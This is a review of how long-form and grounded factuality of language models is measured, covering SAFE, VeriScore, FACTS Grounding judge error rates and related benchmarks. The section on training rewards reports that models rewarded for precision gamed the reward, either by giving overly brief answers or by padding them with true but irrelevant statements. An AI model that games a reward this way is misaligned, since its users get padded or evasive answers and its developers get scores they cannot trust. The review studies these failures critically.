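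Evaluators have chosen K in different ways. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, which gave 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for the real conversations. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 64 on LongFact. The choice can change which answer scores higher. In the table, the long answer would win with K at 32 and the short one with K at 11. A median depends on which models are tested, because adding wordy models raises K, which lowers the scores of concise ones. In Song and colleagues' results, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0, while a later version averaged fewer than nine and scored 43.5. They attribute the later version's low score to its shorter answers.

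Jafari and colleagues call this way of setting K brittle, because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and the University of Washington, drops K. It reports precision and the number of supported claims separately, leaving readers to decide how much to value length.

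### Agreement with human raters

Zhao and colleagues tested SAFE on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full access to the internet checked each claim. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of claims, compared with 70.0% for FActScore's automatic checker. The researchers' own method, BAFE, agreed on 89.3%. It checks a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only if the page does not support the claim. They found that SAFE's five searches often returned duplicates, and that the short extracts on a results page could mislead the model because they lacked context.

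Overall agreement can hide a failure to catch false claims, as it did for one of the GPT-4o judges that Jacovi and colleagues tried. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, give separate results for false claims. They ran SAFE's checking steps, with GPT-4o as the model, on three sets of claims that people had already labeled true or false. They also tested GPT-4o without any search:

| Set of claims | False claims that SAFE passed | F1 on false claims, SAFE | F1 on false claims, no search |
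|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 23% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| FELM-WK | 40% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| BingCheck | 40% | 0.65 | 0.71 |

SAFE accepted between 23% and 40% of false claims as true. Search clearly helped on only one of the three sets. Xie and colleagues suggest that the other two consist mostly of common knowledge, which GPT-4o can judge from memory. Each set has fewer than 100 false claims, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

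High agreement with human raters is also weak evidence if the raters make many mistakes. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE's creators evaluated it only on the FActScore biographies, whose labels came from freelancers working with Wikipedia. A web-searching checker may disagree with such a label because it found a page that the freelancer was not using. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims from Perplexity's biographies that freelancers had marked as unsupported, and found that three of the labels were mistakes. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), pairs of annotators gave the same label to only 74–85% of claims in biographies. If people agree with each other no more often than that, their labels may be too unreliable to distinguish a checker that matches them 84% of the time from a better one.

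The datasets that Xie and colleagues used also have problems. They examined 135 errors by FIRE, their own checker, and found that in 11 cases the human label was probably wrong. In another 33, the text was too vague or subjective to check, or was not a claim at all, such as the bare name "Elvis Presley".

Evidence from outside fact-checking also suggests that crowd workers may be unreliable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels for texts from 14 research papers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with the human coders was 0.20 for crowd workers and 0.33 for language models. A checker could therefore outperform crowd workers and still do much worse than a careful expert.

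### Unsupported claims and false claims

SAFE treats search results as the standard of truth, so its verdicts depend on what Google returns. Xie and colleagues' checker found a search result that listed more than 430 mammal species in the Amazon, when the correct number was 427. Pages also change over time, so the same answer could get a different score next year. *VeriFact* (2025) introduces a test with saved copies of complete web pages, so every evaluator can use the same evidence.

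Most claims that fail the check have no direct evidence against them. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

A checker with only two verdicts would label 144 of these claims unsupported, although the search results contradicted only nine of them. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people had seen stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No result mentioned both the tigers and the era. Other claims were too vague to look up, such as one about an unidentified systematic review.

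Jafari and colleagues also found that unsupported claims were the largest category across all six models and three sets of questions they tested, while contradictions were a smaller one. Contradictions were most common in biographies, where a wrong birth year, for example, conflicts directly with the evidence. As one remedy, *FactBench* (2024) adds a third verdict, "undecidable", for claims that are ambiguous or lack context, but its hallucination score still penalizes them.

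The amount of evidence can therefore change a model's score even if its answers are equally good. Chen and colleagues measured the precision of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, at 25.9% on the 183 biographies, while Jafari and colleagues measured 8.0% for the same model and the same people. Much of the gap probably comes from the evidence, since Chen and colleagues searched the web for each claim and Jafari and colleagues used only a set of documents retrieved for the whole question. Many researchers, including Chen and colleagues, call the share of unsupported claims a hallucination rate. This rate can be far higher than the share of false claims, because it also counts true claims for which the search found no support.

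### Splitting claims and keeping their context

Errors can enter before the search begins, when the answer is split into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) uses the example of a claim about John Smith's views on government regulation. If the claim leaves out what kind of regulation the original sentence was about, a checker may find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and judge the claim false, even though the original sentence may be right.

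SAFE's rewriting step restores missing context, which can cause double counting. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had turned one description into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the search supports them all, the answer gets credit four times for what is mostly one piece of information. *DnDScore* (2024) warns that repeated context can inflate scores, and proposes showing the checker both the short claim and its fuller version. The checker can then judge only the new information while using the rest to understand it.

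Atomic claims have no standard size. *Molecular Facts* (2024) reports that different splitting methods produced between 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography on average. Splitting the same text more finely raises the number of supported claims and, with a fixed K, recall. Setting K to the median reduces this problem if the same method splits every answer.

Some statements lose part of their meaning however carefully a model splits them. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without establishing that the victory solidified the reputation.

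Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to avoid several of these problems. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence as context. It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. The context lets the model replace pronouns as it extracts claims, so VeriScore needs no separate rewriting step. VeriScore also omits SAFE's relevance check, which Song and colleagues say discarded verifiable claims. It then searches Google once for each claim, using the claim itself as the query, and judges the claim against up to ten results.

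Three raters compared the claims that the two methods extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments. But the setup of the comparison favored VeriScore. To save time and money, the researchers ran SAFE without its relevance check. That check might have removed some of the trivial claims that raters disliked, such as "3.2 is a number". The instructions also asked raters to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which is the kind of list VeriScore aims to produce.

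Song and colleagues used VeriScore to compare 16 models on six kinds of writing, with F1@K as the score. GPT-4o had the highest average, 66.5, and Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, had the lowest, 27.4. The results varied widely by task, which a ranking based on LongFact alone would not have shown. GPT-4o scored 86.7 on LongFact, 56.7 on biographies and 51.5 on the real conversations, where four other models, including a small open one, did better.

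Splitting may be a smaller problem in practice than these examples suggest. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, examined how a model had split 120 segments of text and found problems in 11, most of them minor. Correcting those 11 changed their scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120 segments. Splitting may cause more problems in answers that depend on longer arguments. *VeriFact* notes that it works well for simple texts such as biographies but often misses facts that extend over several sentences.

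### Giving more weight to important facts

F1@K doesn't account for how important each claim is, and its recall measures only how many supported claims an answer contains. In the example about *Wonderwall Music*, the release date and the ginger tea count equally, though a user would care much more about a wrong date. In medicine, a wrong dose can do far more harm than a wrong date of discovery.

Jafari and colleagues replace K with a list of facts. Their system retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. The system converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and combines the two into an importance score, in the simplest case by adding them. Recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided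 by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

Suppose the list for *Wonderwall Music* has three facts: the album was Harrison's first solo work (rated 5 and 5, so its importance is 2), he recorded part of it in Bombay (rated 3 and 3, so its importance is 1), and a certain engineer worked on it (rated 2 and 1, so its importance is 0.25). An answer that gives only the first fact covers a third of the list, but its weighted recall is 2/3.25, or 62%.

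The researchers first tested six models with all facts weighted equally. These are the results on 200 LongFact questions for the two models from commercial providers:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per answer (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% | 60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.6% | 42.6% | 36.8% | 38 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall of the six models and the lowest precision. It wrote more than 1.5 times as many claims as GPT-4o mini but covered only slightly more of the listed facts. The extra claims could have raised its score under a metric that counted supported claims.

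The models were fairly good at including the few most important facts and worse at covering everything relevant. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do better on precision than on recall, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall. The lists of facts used to measure recall were short, averaging 7.4 facts per LongFact question, and they leave out any fact missing from the documents the system retrieves. A language model then decides how important the listed facts are. The method therefore replaces an arbitrary number with a series of automatic judgments, each of which can be wrong.

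Another approach is to weight the claims in the answer. VetScore weights them by risk, so a mistake that could harm an animal counts more against the answer than a harmless one.

### Checking research reports

AI systems now write research reports that draw on many scientific papers, and claims in these reports are much harder to check than a date of birth. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, collected 944 claims from 20 such reports and tested several checkers on 621 of them. All of the checkers in this table used GPT-4.1:

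| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% |

About 60% of the test claims were supported, so a checker that passed every claim would have been right more often than SAFE. SAFE rejected most of the supported claims because the evidence for them was spread through long papers, and a search snippet rarely contained it. When these checkers find no evidence, they often default to "unsupported". GPT-Researcher, an agent that searches and writes up what it finds, had the opposite problem and accepted many claims based on loosely related text.

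DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, reads the whole report to understand a claim. It searches for relevant documents and summarizes them, then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again. Checking a claim this way costs $1.16, more than twice what Zhao and colleagues paid to run SAFE on an entire answer. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces the cost per claim to $0.21 and the accuracy to 76.3%.

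The study also had researchers with PhD-level training check reports on questions they had proposed in their own fields. Huang and colleagues hid some claims with known answers among the others, mostly sentences into which they had inserted an error. The experts judged only 60.8% of these correctly. They then reviewed AI checkers' verdicts and evidence over three rounds, changing their own labels when the AI's case was stronger, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. People may be better at judging a well-documented argument than at finding all the evidence themselves. Even specialists missed many errors when they worked alone, which strengthens the objection to using crowd workers as a standard.

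However, the same procedure gives DeepFact-Eval an advantage. In two of the three rounds, experts reviewed verdicts from a version of DeepFact-Eval, so the final labels partly reflect evidence it found. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can fit the labels to a checker's tendencies, and plan for experts to re-examine them periodically. DeepFact-Eval also did well on SciFact, an existing outside set of scientific claims, agreeing with 84.6% of the labels. After reviewing the disagreements, the researchers estimate its accuracy at 94.7%.

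### Claim scores as training rewards

An automatically computed score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. Roit and colleagues had already found that a reward for entailment made summaries less specific. Rewarding the share of supported claims similarly encourages models to say less, because one safe claim is easier to get right than fifty detailed ones. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

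The researchers tried to correct this by having a language model compare each new answer with one from the original model and reward the more informative one. The number of claims barely increased. They attributed this to the original model's long answers, which contained so many hallucinations that the judging model kept rating the shorter, more accurate answers higher. They also tried rewarding the number of claims directly, and concluded that developers have to choose between concise, accurate answers and detailed ones with a higher risk of hallucination.

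Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with VeriScore. They first made VeriScore fast enough for training by running its steps in parallel, which cut the time to check an answer from two minutes to under five seconds. Then they had the model write ten answers to each question and fine-tuned it on the one with the highest precision. Across six sets of questions, average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

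Next came reinforcement learning, with a reward made up of three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. The first part is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant. Setting λ or μ to zero switches off the corresponding part. In the final evaluation, GPT-4o judged which answers were better overall:

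| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

When rewarded for precision alone, the model padded its answers with true statements that had less to do with the question. The answers did not become less detailed. The "+ 1" in the formula may be part of the reason, since an answer with one supported claim and no errors earns only 0.5, while one with fifty earns 0.98. Adding the reward for detail made the padding worse. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose, but GPT-4o's preference for the answers fell to 36.9%. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It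 replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore would rate such an answer highly because it doesn't check whether the claims answer the question.

The relevance reward fixed most of this. Precision was still 23 points above the original model's, and GPT-4o preferred the new answers slightly more often than the old ones. But no human checked the results, and VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final precision figures. The researchers ran VeriScore with different language models for training and evaluation, which reduces the risk that the trained model had learned to exploit one checker's mistakes, but both versions share weaknesses, such as their reliance on search snippets.

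Other models have gained less from this kind of training. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with a VeriScore reward and measured F1@K on five sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 61.5 to 68.0, but Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, fell from 60.6 to 59.9. Teaching Qwen3-4B to decline questions when it was likely to be wrong lowered its score to 37.9, because declining a whole question also loses the claims the model would have got right.

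Luo and colleagues' alternative works on parts of an answer. They used VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 rewrite the final answers to remove or soften anything that came from unreliable steps. They then trained models to produce both the labels and the more cautious answers. This raised Qwen3-4B's score to 63.2, and further training with guidance from a stronger model raised it to 66.1. The approach resembles the faithful uncertainty that Yona and colleagues propose, except that the labels come from web searches, so the model may also learn to leave out true facts that a search failed to confirm.

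## FACTS Grounding: staying with a supplied document

SAFE and its successors search for evidence, and a poor search can make a true claim look unsupported. FACTS Grounding avoids this problem by supplying a document in every prompt. The model has to answer from that document alone, and judge models compare the response with it. The FACTS team released the benchmark in December 2024 and replaced its judges a year later.

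The benchmark grew out of Google's factuality work on Gemini 1.5, and *Gemini 2.5* describes it as an industry standard. However, the meaning of a score depends heavily on the judges, who make enough mistakes to limit how high any model is likely to score.

### What the prompts contain

The benchmark has 1,719 prompts. Google published 860 and kept 859 private so that developers can't train their models on the whole test. A model's score is its average over the two sets. Each prompt contains a document from the web, an instruction to use only that document, and a user's request.

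Outside contractors wrote the requests, some of which read like messages from real users. In one, the user tells a story about visiting a sister in New York, then asks how window-washing robots work and how they will affect the people who do that job now. In another, the user supplies a text about court rulings on medical marijuana and asks only, "What did the first circuit conclude?" In a third, the user asks which famous economists a document mentions, while the instruction requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points in each.

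Medical documents make up 29% of the set, followed by legal (22%), technology (19%), financial (18%), and retail (11%) documents. About 32% of the requests are to find a fact, and another 30% are to find and summarize something. The rest include requests for explanations, comparisons, and lists of pros and cons.

Jacovi and colleagues checked every prompt by hand and removed trivial requests, creative writing tasks and documents that text-recognition software had made unreadable. They also excluded prompts that required expert knowledge, mathematics, complex reasoning or a judgment about an author's tone. A low score is therefore more likely to reflect unfaithfulness to the document than weak arithmetic. But people often want a model to reason about a document, such as to work out what they would owe if they ended a contract early, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model stays grounded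 when it does this.

The longest document in FACTS Grounding has 32,000 tokens, which Google DeepMind equates to roughly 20,000 words, but the average is 2,500 tokens, or about 1,600 words at the same ratio. The overall score therefore mostly reflects performance on documents of a few pages, and a model could score well and still handle long reports poorly.

Since the documents come from the web, models may have read them during pretraining. Jacovi and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the requests are new and people often ask new questions about familiar texts. They add that all the leading models have trained on large amounts of web text, so none has an advantage. Remembering a document also helps much less than it would on a closed-book test, because the model has the document in its prompt. These arguments apply to the documents, but the public requests have also been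 online since December 2024, so later models may have trained on them. Only the private set guards against that.

### Checking that a response answers the request

A model could avoid ungrounded claims by saying almost nothing. If a user supplies a financial report and asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded but too vague to be useful. The benchmark therefore also checks whether a response addresses the request well enough to be eligible. An ineligible response counts as inaccurate even if the document supports every word.

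To check eligibility, a judge lists the instructions in the request and ranks them by importance. It then assesses how well the response meets each one, using a second response as a baseline, and labels the response as having no issues, minor issues or major issues. The first version of the benchmark used Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, and disqualified a response only if all three found major issues.

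This makes the check very lenient. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 responses that people had labeled, and their published error rates are consistent with 300 eligible and 150 ineligible responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of the ineligible responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. A response fails only if all three judges reject it, so together they could have caught at most 19% of the ineligible responses, the share GPT-4o caught alone.

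The paper doesn't specify which of its two error rates refers to ineligible responses, so this is an interpretation. The opposite reading would mean the judges rejected most of the good responses. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that disqualification lowered the nine models' average scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 points.

The eligibility check was lenient partly by design. Jacovi and colleagues wanted the benchmark to focus on grounding and to filter out only the worst responses. But the leniency favors short answers with little detail, which usually pass the check and contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

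### The grounding verdict

Each judge also decides whether the response is grounded, and one ungrounded claim is enough to fail it. The benchmark averages the judges' verdicts instead of taking a majority vote, so an eligible response that passes with two of three judges earns two thirds of a point. The team used several judges partly because models tend to rate their own responses more generously than those of other models.

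A strict rule makes sense for someone who has to rely on an answer. If one sentence in a summary of a medical document is unsupported, the reader usually doesn't know which one and has to check them all. In *MedRiskEval* (2025), other researchers applied a milder rule to 219 of the medical prompts, all with fewer than 5,000 tokens. An OpenAI model labeled each sentence of the responses, and the paper reports the share of sentences that the document supports. One unsupported sentence among thirty lowers that score by about three percentage points, whereas in FACTS Grounding it fails the whole response. However, the share of supported sentences doesn't show how many responses were free of errors. A result of 97% could mean that nearly every response had one bad sentence or that a few responses had many.

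### The cost of length

Failing a response for a single claim makes the score sensitive to length. If each claim has probability *p* of being grounded, and errors are independent of one another, a response with *n* claims passes with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Claims in the response | 98% of claims grounded | 99% of claims grounded | 99.5% of claims grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 95% |
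| 30 | 55% | 74% | 86% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 78% |

At 99% accuracy per claim, a model that writes 10 claims passes 90% of the time, and one that writes 30 passes 74%. To pass as often as the first model, the second would have to cut its error rate per claim by two-thirds.

Real errors are probably not independent. A model that misreads a table in the document may make several false statements, but these count as only one failed response. If errors cluster, the pass rate will be higher than the table of estimates shows. On the other hand, accuracy per claim may fall as a response gets longer. Zhao and colleagues found this with biographies, but those models were writing from memory. A supplied document may prevent some of the decline.

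F1@K, the score introduced with LongFact, can rise when a model adds doubtful claims. In FACTS Grounding, an extra claim can turn a passing grounding verdict into a failing one, but never the reverse. A developer who optimizes a model for one of these scores could easily do worse on the other.

### First results

Jacovi and colleagues tested nine models for the launch. These are the shares of responses that passed, averaged over the three judges and both sets of prompts:

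| Model | Before disqualification | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.2% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% |

The two leading models' scores are too close to rank reliably, since each has a margin of error of 1.8 points. Disqualification was enough to reverse the models' order.

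OpenAI's o1 models came last, about 17 points behind GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had designed them to reason before answering. The paper doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that their responses were longer. At 99% accuracy per claim, a response with 18 claims would pass about 83% of the time and one with 48 claims about 62%, a difference close to the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The paper doesn't report response lengths, so readers can't tell whether the o1 models were less careful or just wrote more.

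The judge models also differed in how many responses they rated as grounded. On the public prompts, o1-preview scored 68.6% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and 49.7% with GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 86.4% and 77.4% with the same two judges. The choice of judge could therefore change a score by more than the gap between most models' scores.

The order of the models was more stable. Jacovi and colleagues had six rankings, one for each combination of judge and prompt set. They merged these using a voting method that compares the models in pairs, and the merged ranking matched the ranking by average score.

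### Version 2

By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 87.8%, according to Google DeepMind's page for the model. Version 2 of the benchmark followed on December 9, 2025, as part of the wider FACTS suite. Google DeepMind announced it as an extended benchmark, but Cheng and colleagues state that the prompts are unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced the three older judges for both the eligibility check and the grounding verdict, and the team slightly revised the judges' grounding prompt. Kaggle now holds the private prompts.

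Scores fell sharply, and by very different amounts:

| Model | Version 1 (June 2025) | Version 2 (December 2025) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% | 74.2% | −13.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 69.6% | 36.2% | −33.4 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 62.1% | 29.3% | −32.8 |

Some of the difference may come from the models' settings. The Gemini model in the June table, for example, was a preview release. But the prompts were the same, so the new judges are the most likely reason for most of the change. Version 1 scores can't be converted to version 2 scores by subtracting a fixed number, because o3's score dropped more than twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A chart that joined the two versions would appear to show models getting much worse at grounding during 2025.

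Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models with version 2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the test, all scored between 69% and 70%. The best Claude model, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 62.1%, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 54.7%. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5.

### How often the judges are wrong

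To choose the new judges, Cheng and colleagues compared several candidates' judgments with human labels on 320 responses. They published each candidate's accuracy, precision and recall, which are enough to calculate its numbers of false positives and false negatives.

Take "grounded" as the label, and call the accuracy A, the precision P and the recall R. If G of the 320 responses are grounded, the judge correctly passes G × R of them and wrongly rejects G × (1 − R). It passes G × R/P responses in total, so the number of ungrounded responses it passes is G × R/P − G × R. The two kinds of mistake must add up to 320 × (1 − A), which gives

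G = 320 × (1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R)

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, A is 75.94%, P is 85.71% and R is 83.33%, so G is 252. GPT-5's figures (71.56%, 89.27% and 72.62%) also give 252, which leaves 68 ungrounded responses. The paper gives the ratio of grounded to ungrounded responses as 79:19, which doesn't add up to 100 and is probably a misprint for 79:21.

The judges' results then look like this, next to those of an imaginary judge that passes everything:

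| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Pass everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded responses passed (of 252) | 210 | 183 | 252 |
| Ungrounded responses passed (of 68) | 35 | 22 | 68 |
| Share of grounded responses rejected | 16.7% | 27.4% | 0% |
| False acceptance rate | 51.5% | 32.4% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 65.3% | 65.2% | 44.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passes about half of the ungrounded responses, and GPT-5 passes about a third. Both are less accurate than a judge that passes every response, which is why the team again used macro-F1 to choose its judges. If the team had ranked the candidates by accuracy, it would have chosen Gemini 1.5 Pro with the old prompt, which was right 80.9% of the time but passed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses.

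Judges that behave very differently can still have nearly equal macro-F1 scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt reached 64.9%, just below GPT-5 with the new one. Gemini wrongly rejected 19 grounded responses and passed 45 ungrounded ones, while GPT-5 rejected 69 and passed 22. The team had faced a similar choice in version 1, between two prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The stricter prompt passed 21% of ungrounded responses, compared with 45% for the other, but it rejected twice as many grounded responses and had a slightly lower macro-F1. The team chose the more lenient prompt.

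The wording of the judge's prompt matters as much as the choice of model. With the old prompt, GPT-5 passed 49 of the ungrounded responses and rejected 18 of the grounded ones. With the new prompt, which Cheng and colleagues describe as slightly modified, it was stricter, passing 22 of the ungrounded responses and rejecting 69 of the grounded ones.

### The highest score a model can expect

These error rates imply a ceiling. Suppose that every response a model writes is grounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash would still reject 16.7% of them and GPT-5 27.4%, so the model's average score would be about 78%. If every response were ungrounded, the judges would pass 51.5% and 32.4% of them, and the model would score about 42%. For a model whose responses are grounded in a fraction *g* of cases, the expected score before any disqualifications is

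score (%) = 41.9 + 36.1 × *g*

The same calculation for version 1 uses a separate set of labeled responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected 5% of the grounded responses and passed 56% of the ungrounded ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 11% and passed 45%, and GPT-4o rejected 17% and passed 32%. These rates give a ceiling of about 89% and a floor of about 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% with these judges in June 2025, which was close to the ceiling.

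The leading scores in version 2 are also close to the new ceiling. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported in March that GPT-5.2 led Kaggle's grounding leaderboard with 76.17%. A model near the ceiling gains very little from being more faithful to its documents. It may gain more by writing in ways the judges are less likely to reject by mistake, such as staying close to the document's wording.

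Subtracting a score from 100 also doesn't give a hallucination rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.2%, the subtraction gives about 26%. If the judges' error rates applied exactly, the formula would put the share of its responses containing an ungrounded claim at about 10%, and most of the rejections would be false alarms.

The narrow range between the floor and the ceiling makes differences between models look smaller than they are. Under the formula, a one-point gap in score corresponds to a gap of nearly three points in how often responses are really grounded. The published margins of error, about two points for most models, don't account for this. They are about as large as would be expected from the limited number of prompts alone, and include nothing extra for uncertainty about the judges.

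If the judges made mistakes at the same rate for every model, the ranking would still be reliable, because a higher *g* would always produce a higher expected score. The ranking becomes doubtful if the judges are harsher on some models than on others.

### Why the error rates don't fit every model

The formula gives impossible results at the bottom of the leaderboard. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%, both below the floor of 42%, which implies that a negative share of their responses were grounded. With the error rates from version 1, o3's older score of 69.6% implies that about 57% of its responses were grounded.

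Disqualifications could explain part of this, since they lower a score without any grounding error. But their effect in version 1 was small, and o4-mini is more than 12 points below the floor. Chance could also contribute, because the test included only 68 ungrounded responses. Each judge's false acceptance rate therefore has a margin of error of 11 or 12 points, and the true floor could be in the low thirties. A floor that low would be consistent with o3's score only if almost none of its responses were grounded.

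A better explanation is that a judge's error rate depends on the responses it reads. Cheng and colleagues also tested the three old judges on the 320 new responses, which allows a comparison with their results in version 1:

| Judge, with a version 1 prompt | Ungrounded responses passed, version 1 test | Ungrounded responses passed, version 2 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 72% |
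| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |

The same models missed far more on the second set. Its ungrounded claims may have been subtler, perhaps because better models wrote the responses. Cheng and colleagues don't specify which models wrote them, and the prompts may not match exactly, because version 1 used different prompts for different judges. Whatever the reason, a judge's error rate on one set of responses doesn't reliably predict its error rate on another. The new judges' false acceptance rates may also rise as the models they grade improve.

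The number of errors in a response should matter too. Suppose a judge misses each ungrounded claim half the time, independently of the others. It would pass a response with three such claims only one time in eight. A model whose bad responses each contain several errors would then have a much lower floor than a model whose bad responses each contain one small error. This could be what happened to o3 and o4-mini.

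Length could lower the ceiling in a similar way. A judge that checks a response sentence by sentence has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long one. If Gemini 2.5 Flash's 17% rejection rate were typical of grounded responses with ten sentences, and false alarms were independent, it would reject 42% of grounded responses with thirty sentences. This would add to the disadvantage longer responses already have because they contain more claims that could be wrong.

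All of these estimates treat the human labels as correct, but some of the labels are probably wrong, as some were in the datasets behind *TRUE*. A strict judge like GPT-5 may have rejected some responses for unsupported claims that the human raters missed. If so, the judges are better than the table suggests and the true ceiling is above 78%. Experts could test this by rechecking the 69 responses that GPT-5 rejected and the raters passed.

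## Answering from memory: SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric

FACTS Grounding gives a model a document that contains everything it needs to answer. Google's two closed-book tests, SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric, give it only a question, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The answer is a name, a date or a number, and a judge model compares it with a reference answer, without having to split it into claims or interpret search results. The hard part is deciding how to score a model that declines to answer. The same results can make a model look like the least or the most prone to hallucinate, depending on that decision.

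### Do short answers predict long ones?

Google built SimpleQA Verified on OpenAI's SimpleQA, which uses short questions because they make factuality much easier to measure. People often ask chatbots for explanations several paragraphs long, however, and Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, left open whether a model that improves on short answers also improves on long ones. Stored knowledge matters even when a model can search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, point out that a model has to understand the acronyms in a question before it can search for them efficiently.

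In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested the link directly. They chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most viewed pages and half from the least viewed. For each topic, they prepared five short questions and one longer request for the same five facts. Sixteen open models answered both versions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers.

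For 73–78% of the facts, a model was either right in both its short and long answers or wrong in both. If the two were unrelated, a model that got 40% right in each format would match on only 52% of facts, so short answers help predict long ones. But most of the matches were facts the model got wrong twice, and short answers predict errors in long answers better than they predict correct ones. If a model got 45% of its short answers and 38% of its long ones right, and matched on 75% of facts, which is typical of the study, about 84% of the facts it missed in the short format would also be wrong in the long one, but only 64% of those it got right would still be right.

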